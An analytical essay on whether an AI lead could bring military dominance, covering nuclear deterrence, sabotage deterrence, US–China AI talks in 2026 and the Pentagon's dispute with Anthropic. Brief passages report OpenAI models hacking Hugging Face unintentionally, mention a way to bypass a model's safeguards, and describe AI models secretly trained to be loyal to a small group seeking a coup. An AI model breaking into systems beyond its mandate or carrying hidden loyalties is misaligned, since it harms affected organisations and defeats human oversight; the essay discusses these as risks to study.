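In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI progresses. If a system went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete the transition before any rival began it, because competitors in past technology races were usually months or years apart. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and none would get very far ahead.

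Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 online essay *Situational Awareness* that an AI lead could bring military dominance. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists who would develop weapons, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce enormous numbers of drones and missile interceptors. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

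In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, including sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft.

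The Gulf War comparison only works if AI greatly speeds up military technology. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. A six-month lead, about what American models have over Chinese ones, would equal only five years. For a six-month lead to match the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times as fast as normal. But Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and much more capable AI.

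Dominance over a nuclear power requires three things:

- The lead has to last.
- The leader has to build and field new weapons before the rival can respond.
- The leader has to neutralise the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Nobody knows whether the American lead will last, and Aschenbrenner himself saw Chinese theft as a serious threat to it.

### Getting weapons into the field

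Armed forces usually take many years to get a new weapon into service. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia class, the next class of American submarines built to carry nuclear missiles. Construction of the first submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. AI could shorten the design work, but people would still have to build the shipyards and train the crews.

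James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms would face these delays, because it needs factories and thousands of small decisions on which different parts of the armed forces will disagree. He suggests that AGI may matter most militarily to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient. Achieving this probably depends more on the country's government and society than on the AI.

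Troops also have to learn to use new weapons well. In May 1940 Germany had fewer tanks than France and Britain, but it concentrated them, gave them radios and trained them to work with aircraft, and France fell in six weeks. Skill also mattered in the Gulf War. The political scientist Stephen Biddle pointed out in 1996 that US Marines with tanks from the 1960s also beat the Iraqis with very few losses. He concluded that new technology was so devastating because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post sentries. A more skilful army might have done much better against the same weapons.

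These delays matter less for software and cheap drones. Ukraine and Russia have both changed their drones within weeks during their war, and a cyberweapon doesn't need a factory. An AI lead would probably affect cyber operations first and submarines last.

### Could AI neutralise nuclear retaliation?

The biggest weakness of the Gulf War comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and interceptors could stop the remaining missiles.

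Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list similar possibilities in *Superintelligence Strategy*, including a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, and a missile defence that could stop any retaliation. They call the result a "strategic monopoly". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Such a defence would have to be almost perfect. If 100 warheads survive a first strike, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, it rises to 90 per cent. The table includes 600 warheads because that was roughly China's whole stockpile in January 2025.

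| Chance of stopping each warhead | All of 10 stopped | All of 100 stopped | All of 600 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

A single failure of missile defence could destroy a city. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. That rate still lets about three through, and more than half of the weapons were slow drones, not missiles.

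Real failures may not be independent, because one type of decoy or one software fault could defeat the whole defence. In the extreme case, the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 100 warheads, compared with 37 per cent if failures were independent, and a 1 per cent chance of stopping none. A government couldn't verify the 99 per cent figure in advance, because it can't rehearse a full nuclear war.

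*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, calculates how much victory would have to be worth to justify a first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of mounting it. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 37 per cent chance of success makes sense only if victory is worth more than about 1,730. With a 90 per cent chance, the threshold drops to about 122. A first strike could therefore tempt a reckless government long before it was close to safe.

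The paper argues that an AGI race has no such restraint, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and the loser couldn't retaliate. But that assumes AGI would neutralise the loser's nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

### Submarines, launchers and decoys

Finding the weapons may be even harder than intercepting them. Light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so navies rely mostly on sound to find submarines, which can hide in millions of square kilometres of ocean.

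Mobile launchers on land were also hard to find in the Gulf War. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's post-war survey couldn't confirm that they had destroyed any launchers. They had hit decoys and ordinary trucks. Sensors have improved a lot since then, and AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data, so mobile launchers are probably easier to find now.

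An attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, because such an attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together. He also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be too hard for any computer.

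The defender can make the problem harder by using more decoys or by choosing routes and positions at random. One suggestion is to keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. A state could counter better missile defences with hypersonic missiles, which change course unpredictably, or with weapons that aren't missiles. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

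An attacker could also try to disable the rival's command system with a cyberattack. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons physically. States can make these cyberattacks harder by further isolating their nuclear systems from other networks.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres very quickly. They also point out that AI could make deterrence less stable without disarming anyone, if commanders took bad advice from it in a crisis.

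Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. Many countermeasures take years to build, and a state may not realise it needs them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises the possibility that AI could find ways to defeat a deterrent faster than armed forces could replace their equipment. If a leader made 30 years of progress in three, a rival moving at the usual speed could lose its deterrent. But the leader would also have to build new weapons in those three years and trust them enough to risk its own cities.

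Fearon seems to be right that nuclear deterrence would survive AI about as capable as people. It is much harder to say anything useful about superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that some imaginable abilities, such as controlling the minds of enemy leaders, would defeat any deterrent, but replies that sensible policy discussion is impossible if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow.

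### Military advantages short of dominance

A leader in AI could gain a large military advantage without neutralising anyone's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "subnuclear dominance". Their examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Such weapons would matter most against countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

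Even this advantage would have limits against a nuclear power. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, where strength and skill decide the winner. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States has a vastly larger economy and arsenal than North Korea but hasn't been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 was also of little use for coercion.

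Better targeting might still help a state seize territory that its rival wouldn't risk nuclear war to keep. Fearon guesses that once both sides have AGI, it will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. He adds that cyberweapons might make governments less willing to start complicated operations, since no government could be sure its own systems would work. But if only one side could shut down the other's communications, that side might have a very large advantage for a while.

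### Why a rival might fight first

States sometimes go to war because they expect to be weaker later. Fearon explained in a 1995 article why negotiation can't always prevent this, and the political scientist Robert Powell extended the argument in 2006. A rising state can promise to treat a declining one well, but it may have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, and there is no world government to force it to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

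Suppose two states are dividing influence worth 100. In a war today, the declining state would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side would suffer losses worth 15. Fighting is therefore worth 60 − 15 = 45 to the declining state and 40 − 15 = 25 to its rival. Any lasting deal that gave the declining state between 45 and 75 would leave both better off than war.

Now suppose that in three years the rival's AI will reduce the declining state's chance of winning to 20 per cent. The rival could then expect 80 − 15 = 65 from a war, so it would break any deal that left it with less. The declining state can therefore count on no more than 35 later, which is less than the 45 it can expect from fighting now. It fights, even though both sides would have preferred a lasting deal. War happens in this example because the declining state's expected loss of position (40) exceeds the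 two sides' combined costs of war (30).

Nuclear weapons greatly increase the expected losses from war. If each side counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 and gives any war a 10 per cent chance of becoming nuclear, each side's expected loss rises from 15 to 115. Fighting is then worth −55 to the declining state, so it would be better off accepting nothing. A nuclear risk of slightly more than 0.5 per cent would prevent the war.

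A state that fears for its survival might accept a much higher risk of nuclear war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "trampling" to mean the United States using AI to threaten another country's survival. Suppose the declining state counts being trampled as a loss of 500 and expects it to happen if it waits or if it fights and loses. Fighting is worth (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 500) − 15 = −155 before counting any nuclear risk, and waiting is worth −500. The state would fight as long as the chance of nuclear war was below about 34 per cent.

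However, a state whose nuclear weapons are secure has little reason to expect to be overpowered. If Fearon is right that AI won't neutralise such weapons, preventive war would be a mistake as well as a disaster. Leaders could still make that mistake. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, stresses that their decisions will depend on what they believe about AI.

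Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Many policymakers still see superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

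### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed close to a strategic monopoly, its rivals could disrupt its AI project, at first covertly or through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to try for a monopoly. They think something like this already exists, and that governments could make it safer by agreeing on how such a conflict might escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

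Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas AI improves in small steps and much of the work is hidden. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that the start of an intelligence explosion would be too late and too unclear to serve as a red line. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued the same year that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

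Sabotage may also fail to do lasting damage, because a company can keep copies of its models and move its work to another data centre. The attacker might not know how much time it had gained. Bombing would be more certain to do damage, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is credible only if the attacker would risk nuclear war over them. The threat could speed up a race by giving the leader a reason to hide its work and finish before anyone could interfere.

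This kind of deterrence seems likely to slow a project down at best. It also requires states to know a lot about each other's AI. They would try to learn this by spying, and a spy inside a lab is hard to tell apart from a saboteur.

### Promises that might be believed

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could instead reassure its rivals. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. It would be better still to offer "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make trampling a rival very difficult or impossible even if a later president wanted to.

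The commitment problem applies to most of these measures. Consequences that look serious today may be trivial to a government that could dominate the world, and its leaders may change. Patell and Guest accept that nothing they propose would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would both become dominant and act aggressively.

A rival that is less certain it will be trampled needs less reassurance. In the example above, a state that put the chance below about 30 per cent would rather wait, even if war carried no nuclear risk. Promises that look weak on their own might therefore be enough to prevent a war, especially if the rival expected to catch up in AI later.

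### Coalitions against the leader

Countries that can't match the leader alone can join forces. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states form alliances mainly against whoever threatens them most, and that how threatening a state seems depends on its distance and intentions as well as its strength. This helps explain why so many countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. An American lead in AI would probably worry China far more than it would worry Japan, while a Chinese lead might bring Japan and the United States closer together.

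A very large lead may discourage opposition. No serious military coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that other countries were too far behind to try. If AI gave one country an overwhelming advantage within months, others might not have time to organise, though a slower rise would give them more time.

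Followers can also cooperate by sharing technology. At the 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group's members, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These would give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. The plan might win China some influence, but a country can use Chinese models without taking China's side in a war.

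### US–China talks on AI in 2026

The United States and China held several rounds of talks on AI in 2026 but did not agree to any limits on AI capabilities. Presidents Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because Washington could learn more from them about China's progress and weaknesses. The first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

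At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The talks are therefore not necessarily limited to AI that exceeds human abilities.

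The US-China communication channel for AI incidents could be useful if one country's AI accidentally broke into the other's military network, since a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House didn't say when the channel would start operating, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

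Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be able to launch major military operations on its own. He also said American labs had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

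VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

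Human control could also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Liao thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may simply follow the machine's recommendations. Fear of a disarming strike would add to the pressure to automate. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions.

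The two governments also talk about AI differently. In September, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*, Xi said that the United States and China should keep AI under human control and could avoid the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. In Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" but that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

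### The cases for racing and for restraint

Supporters of racing argue that somebody will build superintelligence and that the worst outcome would be for an authoritarian government to build it first. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with robot soldiers and police could rule forever, because no coup or popular uprising could succeed. He has little faith in a treaty, because either side could break it and win within months. He also thinks a large lead would make AI safer, because the United States could stop for six months to deal with a dangerous system and still be ahead if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months.

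In the volume she wrote with Brundage, Fearon and others, the political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to move quickly. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals' systems are. A faster and more open race could shorten that period.

The safety argument for racing looks weaker than it did in 2024, because a six-month pause would use up nearly the whole American lead in models. Racing may also encourage the carelessness that a lead is supposed to prevent. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, says competition is already making companies cut corners on safety.

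Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first, both on its own and in cooperation with China. They argue that racing risks a Chinese win, a war, or both countries losing control of AI. They don't think China is yet determined to build superintelligence first, and American racing could change that. If they are wrong about China, though, American restraint could let it take the lead.

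Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race to build superintelligence a trust dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 50 per cent. But if racing alone were worth 4, it should race whatever its rival did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone would be better than neither country building superintelligence. The more likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, the stronger the case for restraint.

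Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen recommend another kind of restraint in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. They want fewer American military commitments abroad but rapid AI development at home, with light regulation and plenty of cheap energy. They think nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so China's pursuit of AI dominance doesn't threaten American survival. A government could follow their advice and still race to build AGI, though it would have less reason to panic if it came second.

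Better security at the leading labs would help whichever policy a government chose. If China could steal the best American models, racing wouldn't produce a lasting lead, and an American decision to develop AI more cautiously wouldn't stop China from using the stolen models recklessly.

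## Can a government turn its companies' AI lead into national power?

A government can turn its companies' AI lead into national power, but only in part, and often by giving up some of the lead. In 2026 the American government was much better at stopping AI companies than at getting what it wanted from them. An order in June led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced public models for almost three weeks. Yet the Pentagon never got Anthropic's models without restrictions, and the company decided when to train its next model. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it seems more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in reaching AGI first.

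Segal notes that public money drove discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas private companies do most AI innovation. In February 2026, OpenAI researchers wrote that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. A government that wants the best models therefore has to get them from a company that built them for other customers.

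### What each way of using a company's lead costs

A state can buy AI, regulate it, compel companies to act, or build its own AI. The table gives rough judgements of each method's drawbacks.

| Method | Speed | Talent | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Quick, because the product exists | Some staff may object to military work | The state depends on a supplier that can refuse |
| Regulation | Tests can hold up a release for weeks | Little effect unless researchers leave | Secret rules make outsiders suspicious |
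| Compulsion | Quick for stopping work, poor for speeding it up | May exclude foreign staff or drive people away | Customers fear losing access overnight |
| State-run project | Slow to set up, perhaps faster later | Security clearance excludes many foreigners | Rivals may see a bid for dominance |

Contracts work best when several companies sell similar models. In June 2026 the White House directed defence and intelligence agencies to use a range of suppliers so that they wouldn't depend on one, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

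An executive order from the same month set up light regulation. Developers can give federal officials early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government has rejected or pulled back several models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

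The White House doesn't plan to publish its testing framework. In Semafor's *View*, Reed Albergotti concedes that secret tests don't inspire confidence, but thinks their real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, especially in cyber operations. If so, the tests turn a company's lead into national power. A 30-day wait uses up about a sixth of a six-month lead, though the developer can keep working on its next model during that time.

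The clearest case of compulsion began on 12 June, when the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic disabled both models, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

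The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with it on standards and releases for future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The 18-day order gave the government a lasting say in what the company releases. It also makes the "voluntary" testing scheme look less voluntary, because companies now know what could happen to their products if they refuse to take part.

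Compulsion is less useful for getting things made. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require companies to fill government orders first, which could get the armed forces more computing time but can't make unwilling researchers come up with good ideas.

Neither the United States nor China is known to have a state-run AGI project, although Aschenbrenner expected the American government to end up with one. Such a project could pool chips and improve security, but it would be very expensive. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year. Private investment in AI was about 0.9 per cent of GDP in 2025, and a secret project would have no customers to help pay for it. Secrecy might also fail, as it did in the Manhattan Project when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

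### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later demanded that Anthropic make it available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court petition that it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

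In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but decided that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

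The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the judges thought that Anthropic's training of the model and theoretical ability to send updates were enough to uphold the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could apply to any AI supplier, because whoever trains a model strongly influences what it will refuse to do. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

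Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to the government and "not a tech company" (Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026)). Blanche is right that the Pentagon decides whom it buys from. But the Pentagon and Anthropic could each hurt the other without being able to make the other give way. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude and ended up removing it from its systems. Anthropic puts its losses at billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

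Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models anyway. Segal writes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon made the designation. In April the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations (The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*). The agency evidently thought the model too useful to give up over a contract dispute.

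### A request to stop and a decision to wait

Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei writes that the labs believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute, though they hadn't done so. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the labs paused the work.

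On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely on what to disclose. They didn't announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. The news agency AFP inferred that the tests were continuing (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). This is reasonable, but the companies may have stopped some of the work without saying so.

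The government learned of the weaknesses from the companies. It then had considerable influence over what the public learned, but apparently less over the research. A way to break common encryption would be extremely valuable to the NSA, but American banks and government offices rely on much of the same encryption. Until they switch to newer standards, which these weaknesses don't affect, a stolen method could do the United States enormous damage.

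Anthropic's training delay shows even more clearly that companies control the pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The government neither ordered nor prevented the delay.

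Amodei called a six-week training delay substantial because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to 12 months (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead, but the United States would lose that much only if its other labs also paused. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic and keeps training, the national lead shrinks by a month at most.

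Outsiders have trouble checking even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when it is ready to resume. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

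A company's freedom to slow down is also limited, because its rivals may not follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, whatever good practices it encourages. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a law would give the state some of the control that companies now have over the pace of AI development.

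### Does Beijing want AGI or wide use?

The Chinese state has stronger tools for controlling companies than the American one. In November 2020 its regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale, by the financial company Ant Group, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record in November 2026, while it was suing the Pentagon. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which Segal says gets technologies such as AI to its armed forces faster.

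This control probably helps to explain why private investment in Chinese AI is so small. After the Ant decision, a wider crackdown on technology companies frightened investors.

Beijing's published plans are mostly about using AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to put AI into many industries, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's March 2026 five-year plan commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which is close to how Ding describes a general-purpose technology.

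Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money to do it with. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, China's strength in robots would matter more than its shortage of chips.

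CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as messy and still developing, and says AGI may never become its guiding aim. Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones. Better evidence against a secret AGI project is that the government hasn't taken control of the country's scattered AI chips. A serious project would need a large share of them, and taking them from Alibaba or ByteDance would be hard to hide.

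American companies have an interest in making China sound more committed than it is. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. We can't infer from this what Beijing will do if American models start to look decisive. It could still order companies to pool their chips, probably faster than Washington could.

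In the United States, AI companies and the government influence each other. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million. But the companies don't all want the same policies. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia calls such controls misguided. A Chinese company that disagreed with its government on a question like this could not say so nearly as openly.

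### How an AI lead can weaken a country

The country that builds the most capable AI systems is likely to be the first to lose control of one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though OpenAI had not intended it. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, Amodei cited the incident and warned that more capable systems could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

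Damage on the scale of $300 billion, about 1 per cent of American GDP, would be a disaster, but it wouldn't change which country was the leading power. China would probably suffer too, because rogue software can cross borders. Much more capable AI could cause accidents that do far more damage.

Data centres have become unpopular with people who live near them. In November 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so companies can still build elsewhere, but they may have to accept worse sites or wait longer for power. China is unlikely to have this problem, because its residents can't vote on data centres.

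Trump has tried to keep public support without slowing the AI industry. Before the elections, executives signed a commitment at the White House to police their own models better, and Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump puts outpacing China and keeping AI's economic gains ahead of public worries. A later government may not keep those priorities if the worries continue to grow.

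Falling share prices are a more immediate danger, since American AI depends so much on private money. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, according to The Next Web, and the main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Spending on AI also supports American growth, so a sudden stop would slow the economy as well as the labs. Investors were still willing to fund AI, however, and Anthropic raised $81 billion two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall.

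A crash in AI investment might not end the American lead. The Nasdaq fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, yet American companies went on to dominate the internet, partly by using cables laid by firms that had since gone bankrupt. AI chips would be less useful after a crash, because they go out of date in a few years, while cables can last for decades. China's labs might also lose funding if investors everywhere turned against AI, though state money would leave them better protected than American labs.

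The effect of job losses is harder to predict. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Losses of that size would probably produce strong pressure to restrict AI, first in the country that used it most. So far, AI has had little visible effect on American productivity, which suggests that it isn't yet replacing workers on anything near that scale. China would face the same pressure if its firms automated office work, but its shrinking workforce may make some of the losses easier to absorb.

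AI could also help a small group seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that AI could replace many of these people. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that robot soldiers obeying one person wouldn't refuse. The group could be politicians, generals or employees of an AI company who had secretly trained its models to be loyal to them.

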